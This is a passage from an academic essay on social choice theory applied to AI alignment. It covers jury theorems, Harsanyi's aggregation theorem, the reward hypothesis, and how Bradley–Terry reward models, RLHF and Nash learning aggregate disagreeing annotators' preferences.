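A reviewer approves a good model only when right about both premises, which happens 49% of the time, so the reviewers are competent on each premise but not on the conclusion. With 1,001 reviewers, conclusion-based voting would release a good model only about 26% of the time, while premise-based voting would almost always release it. In a panel of three, however, premise-based voting also releases more unsafe models. Choosing between the methods then requires judging how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to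 withhold a good one.

So issuewise independence isn't a general requirement for tracking the truth. But without it, someone has to decide which judgments count as premises, and List and Pettit point out that nothing about a statement marks it as a premise. One person may start from the conviction that nobody should release the model and infer that it is unsafe, while another reasons in the opposite direction.

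The choice of premises affects the result. In the GDP example, the median estimates are 106,000 euros for productivity, 26 million for employment and 2,900 billion euros for GDP. Taking productivity and employment as premises lowers GDP to 2,756 billion euros. Taking productivity and GDP as premises raises employment to 27.4 million, and taking employment and GDP raises productivity to about 111,500 euros. All three sets of estimates are coherent. Dietrich and List recommend the premise-based approach mainly where it is clear which variables determine the others, and they warn that this may not be clear in an economy or a climate.

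### Values and the missing fact

Jury theorems apply only where a decision can be correct or incorrect by a standard independent of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is controversial whether values can be correct in this way. A model's accuracy is mostly a question of fact, but its safety depends partly on how often it causes harm, which is also factual, and partly on how much harm is acceptable.

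Experiments suggest that this difference matters in practice. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made better collective judgments when they discussed a question before answering than aggregation alone could produce. The tasks, which included estimating a physical quantity and forecasting events, had answers that could be checked.

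Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, examined 1,980 discussions within groups of five AI agents on topics from citizens' assemblies. Discussion made the groups only slightly more consistent, roughly in the sense that agents who shared reasons also shared conclusions. The gains were mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones.

One way to give reviewers a question with a true answer is to ask what the stakeholders value, for example, "Would most patients at this hospital accept one wrong answer in a thousand?" Theorem 4 then applies if the reviewers are competent and independent in judging the answer. This condition is demanding because reviewers from similar backgrounds may share the same misconceptions about patients.

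Another way is to ask each stakeholder which option serves them better, a question they can answer correctly or incorrectly. Suppose model A would serve 600 of 1,000 patients better and model B would serve the other 400 better, and each patient has an independent 70% chance of recognising which model is better for them. Model A would get 540 votes on average and win a majority more than 99% of the time. The vote reliably identifies the model that serves more patients better, but not necessarily the one with the greater average benefit.

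But when the target is what most people value, even a perfectly accurate rule can give incoherent results. Suppose the three reviewers are the stakeholders, and their answers report exactly what each finds acceptable. Most of them accept the model's level of accuracy, most accept its level of risk, and most don't want the developer to release it. These facts don't contradict one another, because each is about a different majority. They look incoherent only if someone reads them as one person's opinions. A rule that has to return a coherent set of majority opinions must get at least one of them wrong, so a developer who wants to know what these people value would learn more from the three separate tallies.

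## Whether coherent preferences fix a measure of welfare

Separate tallies can show accurately what most people accept, but a developer who must choose one option still needs to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses. Rankings and votes don't record how large those gains and losses are. Coherent preferences might help. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) showed that if everyone's preferences about gambles are coherent, and the group's are too, a group that respects unanimity must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Such a sum looks like total welfare, so Harsanyi's result is the best argument that coherence yields a measure of something people value.

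### Utilities from gambles

Harsanyi relied on a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It derives numbers from people's choices between lotteries, which give each option with a known probability. It works for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms. Preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive, just like a coherent ranking of options, and they must also satisfy independence and continuity:

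- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.
- Continuity: if someone ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person with coherent preferences has a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the lottery they prefer. The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, but the ratios between differences in utility are fixed.

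Suppose person 1 likes option X best and Z least, so we give these options utilities of 1 and 0. If person 1 is indifferent between Y for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Z, then Y has a utility of 0.6. Person 2 likes Z best and X least, and is indifferent between Y for certain and a lottery with a 30% chance of Z and a 70% chance of X. Person 2's utilities for X, Y and Z are therefore 0, 0.3 and 1.

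### Harsanyi's theorem

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, puts the theorem in terms of "coherent" preferences. The word is more demanding here than it was for rankings, because it covers preferences about uncertain prospects too. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give a version with three premises:

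1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms.
2. The collective preferences satisfy them as well.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the collective.

Conclusion: if V₁, …, Vₙ are the individuals' expected utilities, there are fixed numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that the collective's expected utility is

V = a₁V₁ + … + aₙVₙ + b

The third premise allows negative weights. Making every weight positive requires that the collective also prefer one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The weights are unique only if nobody's utilities are a weighted sum of other people's plus a constant. If two people have identical utilities, for example, only their combined weight is determined.

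A comparison of two coin tosses shows why the result is a sum. By the third premise, collective utility can depend only on the individuals' utilities, so write W(a, b) for the collective utility of an option that gives person 1 utility a and person 2 utility b. Consider these lotteries:

- Heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0).
- Heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b).

Both give person 1 an expected utility of a/2 and person 2 an expected utility of b/2. Both people are indifferent, so the collective must be too. Since the collective also ranks lotteries by expected utility,

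½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

If we set W(0, 0) to zero, this becomes W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b), so the two people's contributions add up. Comparing getting (a/2, 0) for sure with a coin toss between (a, 0) and (0, 0) shows in the same way that halving someone's utility halves their contribution. The same argument works for other proportions, so each person's contribution is a fixed weight times their utility. This sketch assumes that options with all these utilities exist, which the full theorem doesn't require.

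For the two people above, the theorem rules out Y as the collective's best option, which their rankings alone could not do. Those rankings are exactly opposed, so pairwise majority and the Borda count both leave X, Y and Z tied. But a lottery with a 65% chance of X and a 35% chance of Z gives the two people expected utilities of 0.65 and 0.35, and both prefer this to Y, which gives them 0.6 and 0.3. By unanimity, the collective must rank the lottery above Y. Coherent preferences can't rank a lottery above both of its prizes, so X or Z must also rank above Y.

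### Doubts about the premises

*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes the unanimity premise as an expression of ethical individualism, because it makes moral evaluation depend only on how things look for each individual. This leaves out equality between people, as the two coin tosses show. When a and b both equal 1, the first toss always leaves the two people equally well off, while the second always leaves one with everything and the other with nothing. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself could prefer the first toss, even though neither of the two people does. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that this is a principled reason to reject unanimity about gambles.

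The economist Peter Diamond questioned whether a group's preferences should satisfy independence. Suppose one person prefers X, another prefers Z, and the group regards X and Z as equally good. Independence then requires the group to be indifferent between choosing X and tossing a coin between X and Z, even though the coin toss gives each person a chance of getting their favourite and seems fairer.

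The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Suppose two colleagues share an AI assistant that will give priority to whichever of them wins a contract. Each is 90% sure of winning, so both prefer this to equal priority, but they agree only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) suggests using one set of probabilities, such as those of the agent doing the aggregating, to work out what each person would ideally prefer. This restores the theorem but replaces some of people's actual preferences.

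### How much each person counts

Someone who accepts every premise still has to choose the weights. The table shows the scores of the three options under different weights for person 1 and person 2.

| Weights | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |

Equal weights leave X and Z tied, and the other choices each produce a different winner. All three rankings are coherent and respect unanimity, so neither property determines which weights are right.

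The effect of equal weights depends on the scale used for each person's utilities. Person 2's preferences would be the same if we wrote the utilities as 0, 3 and 10, but the unweighted sums would then be 1 for X, 3.6 for Y and 10 for Z. Setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1 avoids such arbitrary differences, but it treats a person choosing between two nearly identical chatbots as having as much at stake as a person whose job depends on the choice.

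Greaves concedes that Harsanyi's argument supports at most a weighted sum of individual utilities. She notes that adding an anonymity axiom can make the weights equal. But the axiom involves exchanging two people's utility levels, which is only meaningful if their utilities are already on a common scale, so the axiom can't create that scale.

Harsanyi also proposed imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming each member of the group. This makes equal treatment vivid, but the observer has to decide whether it is better to be person 1 under X or person 2 under Z, so the comparison between people comes from the observer's own judgment. The philosopher John Rawls thought people who didn't know their place in society would protect whoever ended up worst off. If the two utility scales are comparable, protecting that person would favour Y, the only option that gives neither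 person zero.

Some economists look for a common unit in experience. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness to argue for comparisons between people. If person 2 could distinguish twice as many steps between X and Z as person 1, person 2 would get twice the weight and Z would win. Greaves observes that the Borda count rests on the same idea, since it measures the gap between two options by counting the options ranked between them. She sees no particular reason why the number of steps should match how much a change matters. This seems right, because a person with finer perception doesn't obviously have more at stake.

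Harsanyi held that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information about the individuals is available. Some facts clearly help in setting the weights. For example, if the choice would take a minute a week from person 1 and an hour a day from person 2, most people would give more weight to person 2's 0-to-1 utilities. But those facts come from outside the preferences over lotteries.

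The theorem also puts little constraint on how the weights should respond when people's preferences change. Weymark, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), classifies it as a single-profile result, meaning it takes one fixed set of individual preferences (a profile) as given. If person 1's preferences changed slightly, the group could switch its weights from 2:1 to 1:2 and satisfy every premise both before and after. A measure of what people value shouldn't reverse its weights because of a slight change, so tracking their values requires a further condition connecting one profile to the next.

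### Whether utility is welfare

Even if everyone agrees on the weights, the weighted sum might not measure total welfare, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities describe choices among lotteries. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" whose sum could be social welfare. A person's utility for Y shows which gambles they would accept in place of Y, but not necessarily how well off Y would make them.

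Weymark added that even the linear form depends on which utility functions we choose to represent people's preferences. Any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same preferences, although its expected value may no longer rank lotteries as the person does. If we replaced every individual's nonnegative utility with its square, a weighted sum of the square roots of the new utilities would represent the same collective ranking.

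To see why this matters, suppose each person's welfare is the square root of their utility.

| Option | Person 1's welfare | Person 2's welfare | Total utility | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 1.32 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Y has the lowest total utility but the highest total welfare. Each person's preferences are the same as before and satisfy all four axioms. The difference is that these two people take risks with their own welfare. Person 1 regards a guaranteed welfare of 0.77 as no better than a gamble with an expected welfare of 0.6.

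Economists' use of the word "utility" makes this problem easy to overlook. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome advises philosophers not to use it for a person's good, because that habit has led to mistakes in economics since the middle of the twentieth century. Anyone who uses "utility" both for what represents a person's preferences and for that person's good can move from a theorem about gambles to a conclusion about welfare without noticing the missing step.

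### Bernoulli's hypothesis

The missing step is Bernoulli's hypothesis, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. It is the claim that the best prospect for a person is the one with the highest expected good. If it is true, and person 1 ranks lotteries by how good they are for person 1, then Y lies 60% of the way from Z to X in welfare. The square-root example is then impossible, because no gamble with an expected welfare of 0.6 could be as good for someone as a certain welfare of 0.77.

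Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, defends the hypothesis by connecting how we weigh goods across possible outcomes, across people, and across times in a life. If a single set of numbers adds up properly in all three settings, it has a better claim to measure amounts of good than numbers that only describe gambling.

This is a serious argument, but it concerns what is better for people. Greaves also takes Harsanyi's theorem to be about which lotteries are better for each person, whereas Harsanyi and most commentators take it to be about what people prefer. The two readings differ whenever people want things that are bad for them. Welfare is only one of several possible targets, and a developer who collects preferences can't use Bernoulli's hypothesis to infer welfare from them without also showing that people prefer what is better for them.

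### Can a utilitarian reject the equation?

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen without assuming that utility is welfare. They imagine an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, as nineteenth-century utilitarians did before von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. They then assume that this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying the expected-utility axioms and respecting unanimous indifference. They prove that each person's welfare must then equal their utility, apart from the choice of zero and unit, given some technical conditions that include enough diversity in people's preferences.

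The square-root example illustrates the argument. The observer ranks Y above X and Z, so expected utility requires ranking Y above every lottery between them. But both people prefer the 65–35 lottery to Y, so the observer must either overrule them or abandon expected utility. If the observer must also respect strict unanimous preferences, a utilitarian who accepts both of Harsanyi's demands can't hold that welfare is the square root of utility.

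This makes the objection harder to defend than it first seems, but still tenable. If both people are reckless with their own welfare, an observer who cares about welfare has a good reason to overrule their choice of the lottery. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that someone can avoid their conclusion by rejecting the axioms or unanimity under risk. They present the result as an answer to Sen, not as a proof of utilitarianism, and it allows unequal weights.

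### Is there an independent scale?

Greaves thinks the dispute is mostly about words. Sen's challenge assumes that "well-being" already refers to a definite quantity, which might or might not match utility. She suspects that the term did not refer to a definite quantity, at least before the 1940s.

She draws a comparison with someone moving cubic packages who asks whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the surface area or volume. Ordinary usage settles which of two cubes is bigger, but not what "twice as big" means. Broome similarly doubts that we have "a clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative".

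If this is right, Harsanyi could reasonably stipulate that differences in well-being are differences in utility. This would make a vague word precise without changing the subject, much as physicists after Einstein had to decide which of two quantities to call "mass". Fleurbaey and Mongin's separate welfare numbers would then have no definite meaning, so no theorem could connect them to utility.

Greaves considers other ways to fix the scale, such as counting distinguishable levels of happiness or measuring whatever in the brain produces it. She argues that the utility scale has an advantage because it comes from judgments about which risks are worth taking, so it reflects how much each change matters. Her conclusion about the meaning of "well-being" is tentative.

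Her reply helps the utilitarian theorist more than the developer. A stipulation can make it true that a score measures "well-being", but it isn't evidence that users care about what the score measures. Person 1 might say that Y is nearly as good as X, yet give up Y for a 60% chance of X. Perhaps "nearly as good" has no precise meaning here, or perhaps person 1 enjoys gambling. Asking person 1 to explain the choice would provide some evidence, which redefining "well-being" can't do.

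### When a goal fits into one reward

Many AI agents learn by maximising a reward, a number they receive at each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of such a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

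They represent a goal as preferences over lotteries whose prizes are histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. The four axioms give every history a utility. The reward for a step can then be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened, so computing it could require remembering the whole history.

To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiply the difference in utility between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. The five axioms hold exactly when some reward r gives

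u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. If γ is always 1, delaying a good history by one step costs nothing. If it is below 1, later rewards count for less.

Some sensible goals fail these conditions. Suppose a developer wants an agent to be as useful as possible, provided that its average safety score doesn't fall below zero. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, outcome P has a usefulness of 1 and a safety score of −1, and outcome Q has a usefulness of 0 and a safety score of 1. An even chance of P or Q meets the safety requirement, while P alone doesn't, so the developer prefers the lottery to P. Mixing each option equally with Q turns the lottery into a 25% chance of P and turns certain P into a 50% chance, with Q otherwise. Both now meet the requirement, and the second is more useful, so the preference reverses. This violates independence, so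 no single reward of the usual kind can express the goal.

Stakeholders might well want a limit on average harm. Requiring a coherent scalar reward would then exclude that goal before anyone had measured how many stakeholders hold it.

The axioms don't determine whose goal the reward represents, even when they all hold. Bowling and colleagues cover the common case in which a designer has the preferences and a separate agent receives the reward. The reward then represents the designer's preferences, and it represents the users' values only as far as those preferences do. How well rewards trained on many people's comparisons serve those people on average is a separate, empirical question.

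### People who discount the future differently

Combining several people's rewards creates a further difficulty if some are more patient than others. Pitis illustrates it with one agent that has two objectives, work and play. Each day of play is worth 0.5, and each day of work is worth 0.3. The value of play halves with every day of delay, while work keeps 90% of its value. Adding the two objectives gives these totals:

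| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table, even though both objectives are coherent and their sum respects unanimity.

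Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Dynamic consistency requires an agent's present preferences about tomorrow's actions to match the preferences it will have tomorrow. Suppose two objectives have weights w₁ and w₂ and keep fractions γ₁ and γ₂ of their value with each step of delay. If the weights are constant and the combined preferences keep a fraction γ, dynamic consistency and Harsanyi's theorem together require

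w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

With nonzero weights, this is possible only if γ₁ and γ₂ are equal, so no rule with constant weights can meet all the conditions for people who differ in patience.

The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. If work and play start with weights of 1, their weights are 0.9 and 0.5 the next day. Always working is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

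For a single procrastinator, this looks like an improvement. It is more troubling if the objectives belong to two people, such as a couple who share a household robot. If they discount the future at the same rates as play and work and start with equal weights, the impatient person's weight falls to about 0.3% of the patient person's after ten steps. The impatient person still cares about what happens on the tenth day when it arrives, but the robot now gives their preferences almost no weight. Requiring coherence over time has changed how much each person counts, without any argument that one of them matters less.

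Pitis recognises the problem and argues against relying on dynamic consistency over long periods, since it leaves whoever decides first in control of everything afterwards. One alternative, which Pitis calls historical discounting, gradually moves the weights back towards those that people's current preferences would support. In a test, the agent's taste for play shifted over ten steps towards playing only occasionally. A fully consistent agent played once and then worked forever, which was worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. With slight historical discounting, the agent played once, worked for 50 steps, and then played every tenth step, which was worth 3.198. The later preferences therefore eventually affected what the agent did, with almost no loss of value by the first day's standards.

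## Reward models trained on people who disagree

Harsanyi's theorem starts from each person's utilities, but AI developers rarely have these. They usually have annotators' choices between two responses, and they fit one reward to all the choices together. That reward is always coherent, but whether it favours the responses that serve people best depends on how the fitting procedure treats disagreement among annotators.

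### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s. It gives each response a number r and assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring a to b is

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If two responses have equal rewards, an annotator has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A lead of 1 raises the chance of choosing the higher-reward response to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training fits the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising a loss that for each comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The loss is 0.31 if the winner's reward is 1 point higher than the loser's, and 1.31 if it is 1 point lower.

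A reward model gives every response a single number, so its ranking is complete and transitive whatever the annotators chose. Suppose two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every pair when the actual split is two to one. The ranking's consistency comes from using single numbers, so it is not evidence that the annotators' preferences are consistent.

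The model also doesn't distinguish disagreement from error. If three-quarters of annotators firmly prefer a and the rest firmly prefer b, the best fit puts a ahead by log 3, or about 1.1. A single annotator who thought a was better but chose b by mistake a quarter of the time would give the same lead. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" representative user. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly treats the loss function as an implicit voting rule, which compresses differing preferences into one behaviour and doesn't identify a uniquely correct reward.

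### Which voting rule it is

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identified the rule. The paper studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instructions they received. In Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, people judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in another. If a developer trains a reward model on both parts together, the model's input doesn't include which standard applied.

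They prove that when context is hidden, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, here the average probability that a response beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can give any response any number. Leaving aside a small penalty that keeps the rewards finite, we can see why from the condition that the best fit satisfies for each response a:

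sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of the actual share preferring a to b

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for *a* when *a* is compared once with each rival, and the right side is the number *a* actually gets. A response with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins. Ranking responses by reward therefore gives the Borda order.

Reward models therefore share the strengths and weaknesses of the Borda count. They can rank a response lower because of which other responses the developer included, as in the example of the restaurant listed by floor. Moving an option to the bottom of one ranking can also change which option wins a Borda count, so annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

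Their alternative, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range is a sign to the developer that some hidden difference may matter. Trained on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, the method detected the conflict between the two standards. Penalising responses with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. The method preserves evidence of disagreement that a single number would hide, though it doesn't settle whose preferences should prevail.

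### How much people care

If annotators could report their utilities on a common scale, a developer could fit the reward by ordinary least-squares regression, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward would converge to the average utility. Comparisons contain less information than reported utilities. For example, suppose 60% of a chatbot's users slightly prefer response A, while the other 40% strongly prefer B. Each user chooses A with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where u is that user's utility and β measures how strongly choices depend on differences in utility.

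| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A (β = 5) | Chance of choosing A (β = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 0.6 | 0.5 | 62% | 95% |
| 40% of users | 0 | 1 | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| All users | 0.36 | 0.70 | 38% | 57% |

B's average utility is nearly twice A's. When β is 5, A wins 38% of comparisons, so B gets the higher fitted reward. When β is 30, A wins 57% and gets the higher reward, although nobody's utilities have changed. The order switches at a β of about 16.

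The noisier choices give the better result because how often people pick each option shows how strongly they prefer it. At a β of 5, users in the majority prefer A so slightly that they often pick B, while users in the minority almost never pick A. At a β of 30, both groups nearly always choose their favourite, so a mild preference looks almost the same as a strong one and the comparisons show little more than how many people prefer each option.

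The same point holds in general when β is small. The function σ is almost straight near zero, so the share of comparisons that A wins is approximately

½ + (β/4) × (average utility of A − average utility of B)

The response with the higher average utility then wins. But results close to 50% take a lot of data to interpret. If β were 0.1 in this example, A would win about 49.2% of comparisons, and a developer would need roughly 14,000 comparisons for the shortfall from 50% to reach two standard errors.

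Annotators reveal how strong their preferences are by wavering on close calls, so one who always gives the same answer to the same question doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. This is a problem for anyone who treats repeatability as a sign of quality. But if people waver because they are tired or clicking at random, their inconsistency doesn't reveal the strength of their preferences either.

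The annotators' comparisons also depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility, so a careful annotator looks the same as one who has more at stake. Treating everyone's β as equal removes this ambiguity, but it means comparing utilities across people, which the annotators' comparisons alone can't justify.

### The cost in average utility

Gölz and colleagues use distortion to measure how badly this can turn out. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same β, and that comparisons are unlimited. In the example with a β of 30, choosing A gives a ratio of 0.70 to 0.36, or about 1.9, so any method that chooses A there has a distortion of at least 1.9.

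They prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. This is close to β/2 unless β is small. The proof uses a population whose comparisons hide the best option. For instance, let β be 5, and suppose just under 20% of people value option S at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value S at 0 and everything else at 0.1. S then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because its few supporters choose it nearly every time and its many opponents only mildly dislike it. People are indifferent between the remaining options, so those comparisons split evenly too. With every pair at 50%, the data give no clue that S is special, yet its average utility is about 0.20 and that of every other option is about 0.08.

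More comparisons from each person could help, because a sophisticated method might detect that the same people keep choosing S. But the lower bound still applies to any method that gives little weight to an option that loses a majority vote against every other option, as the Borda count and most other respected voting rules do. In principle, a developer could avoid the problem by repeating the same comparisons with each annotator many times and recording who answered. The Bradley–Terry fit would then recover the differences between each person's utilities, but real annotators might simply remember their earlier answers.

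Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of preference training, fits a Bradley–Terry reward and then trains the AI system to score highly on it. Gölz and colleagues show that if nothing limits how far training can change the system, the method's distortion is at most the square of the lower bound, or about β²/4, and for large β is at least about β. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion.

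They find a better guarantee for Nash learning from human feedback. This method is based on a game in which two players each choose a way of responding, and the player whose responses people prefer more often wins. It returns a way of responding that no permitted rival beats on average. In the Condorcet cycle above, it gives each of the three responses a third of the time, so the method with the better guarantee doesn't need to produce a coherent ranking.

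Its distortion exactly matches the lower bound, and the proof is short. Write U(x) for the average utility of x. For any two options x and y,

share preferring x to y − ½ ≤ β(U(x)/4 − ℓU(y)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β

The same inequality holds for mixtures of responses. Nash learning wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. If x is the Nash result and y is that rival, the left side is at least zero, so U(x)/4 is at least ℓU(y). The ratio U(y)/U(x) is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound.

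To choose a value for β, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a person would choose the worst option over the best 1% of the time, which gives a β of about 4.6. At that value, Nash learning has a distortion of about 2.34, so it delivers at least 43% of the best achievable average utility. For standard training without a limit, their upper bound on distortion guarantees only about 18%.

These are worst cases, and a method with a better worst case doesn't always give a better result. In the example with two responses and a β of 30, A beats B by 57% to 43%, so Nash learning also chooses A and fails the minority who care most.

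The results for unlimited training also apply to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous chatbots. According to Gölz and colleagues, in the worst case the top-ranked model could have only about 1/β of the average utility of another model on the list. They are also concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, since the fitted ranking can depend heavily on which pairs people see.

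### Staying close to the original model

Developers normally limit how far training can move an AI system from its original behaviour. They usually measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the new system gives every response the same probability as the old one. Such a limit can make standard training much worse for average utility.

Gölz and colleagues show this with three responses, here with a β of 5 and a minority of 3%:

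| | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose almost every comparison in the data includes response c. Response a beats c 3.2% of the time, and response b beats c 3.6% of the time because b has a few enthusiastic supporters. The fitted reward model therefore gives b a higher reward than a, even though a would beat b in 71% of direct comparisons. Those comparisons are too rare to affect the fit.

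This does no harm if training can choose c, which has the highest reward. But suppose the original system almost never produces c and otherwise splits evenly between a and b. A moderate limit lets training move all the way from a to b, but not to c. Standard training then moves almost entirely to b, which has less than a sixth of a's average utility. With a β of 10 and a suitably smaller minority, a's average utility can be 500 times b's. In general, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper bound if the two responses in each comparison aren't drawn independently.

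Nash learning keeps its distortion near β/2 under any such limit because it compares the permitted ways of responding directly with each other. The exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the original system tends to produce. That mismatch disappears when the compared responses come from the original system, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be in that case.

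### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, so a reward that could give any number to any response would rank A above B whenever all the annotators did. Real reward models must also score responses that nobody has compared, so they calculate the reward from features of the response, which limits the scores they can give. A linear reward, the simplest kind, represents each response as a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results.

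*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-fitting linear reward can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses. It holds even when the developer has every annotator's complete ranking and each ranking could come from a linear reward.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a smaller example that shows the cause. It has only one annotator, so preferences are trivially unanimous. Each response has two features, which the annotator weights 0.5 and 1. The developer looks for the pair of weights with the lowest loss among pairs whose squares add up to 1.

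| Response | Features | Annotator's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The annotator ranks the responses a, c, b, but the fitted reward ranks them a, b, c. The weights do minimise the loss, so training did not fail. Response a is far from both b and c, so the loss depends mostly on how far a's reward exceeds theirs, and the best weights are almost exactly (1, 0). Responses b and c are so close together that their order hardly affects the loss. Ranking c above b would require the second weight to exceed the first, which would lower the loss on that pair by about 0.005 but raise it on the other two pairs by about 0.18.

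Without the limit on the weights, the developer could copy the annotator's weights and multiply them by a huge number, and all three losses would approach zero. Several annotators can create a similar limit by disagreeing. If some prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, any large gap between the two rewards causes a large loss on the comparisons that favor the option with the lower reward, which keeps the weights small.

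The example in Ge and colleagues' proof works this way. A majority ranks six responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the rest rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the best fit puts c above c′. (Later researchers found a wrong value in the proof, and report that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that Pareto optimality matters even if thousands of annotators are rarely unanimous, because the voters can be principles instead of people. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a written list of principles guides the comparisons. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response will often be better than another on all three. Violating Pareto optimality would then mean giving a higher reward to a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful, which no plausible account of what stakeholders value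 would support.

### Trying to repair the reward

Hollender and Kraiczy show that making the reward more flexible doesn't by itself solve the problem. For polynomials of any fixed degree, they construct a set of responses, with only two features and three voters, on which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. They prove the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the weights are suitably bounded.

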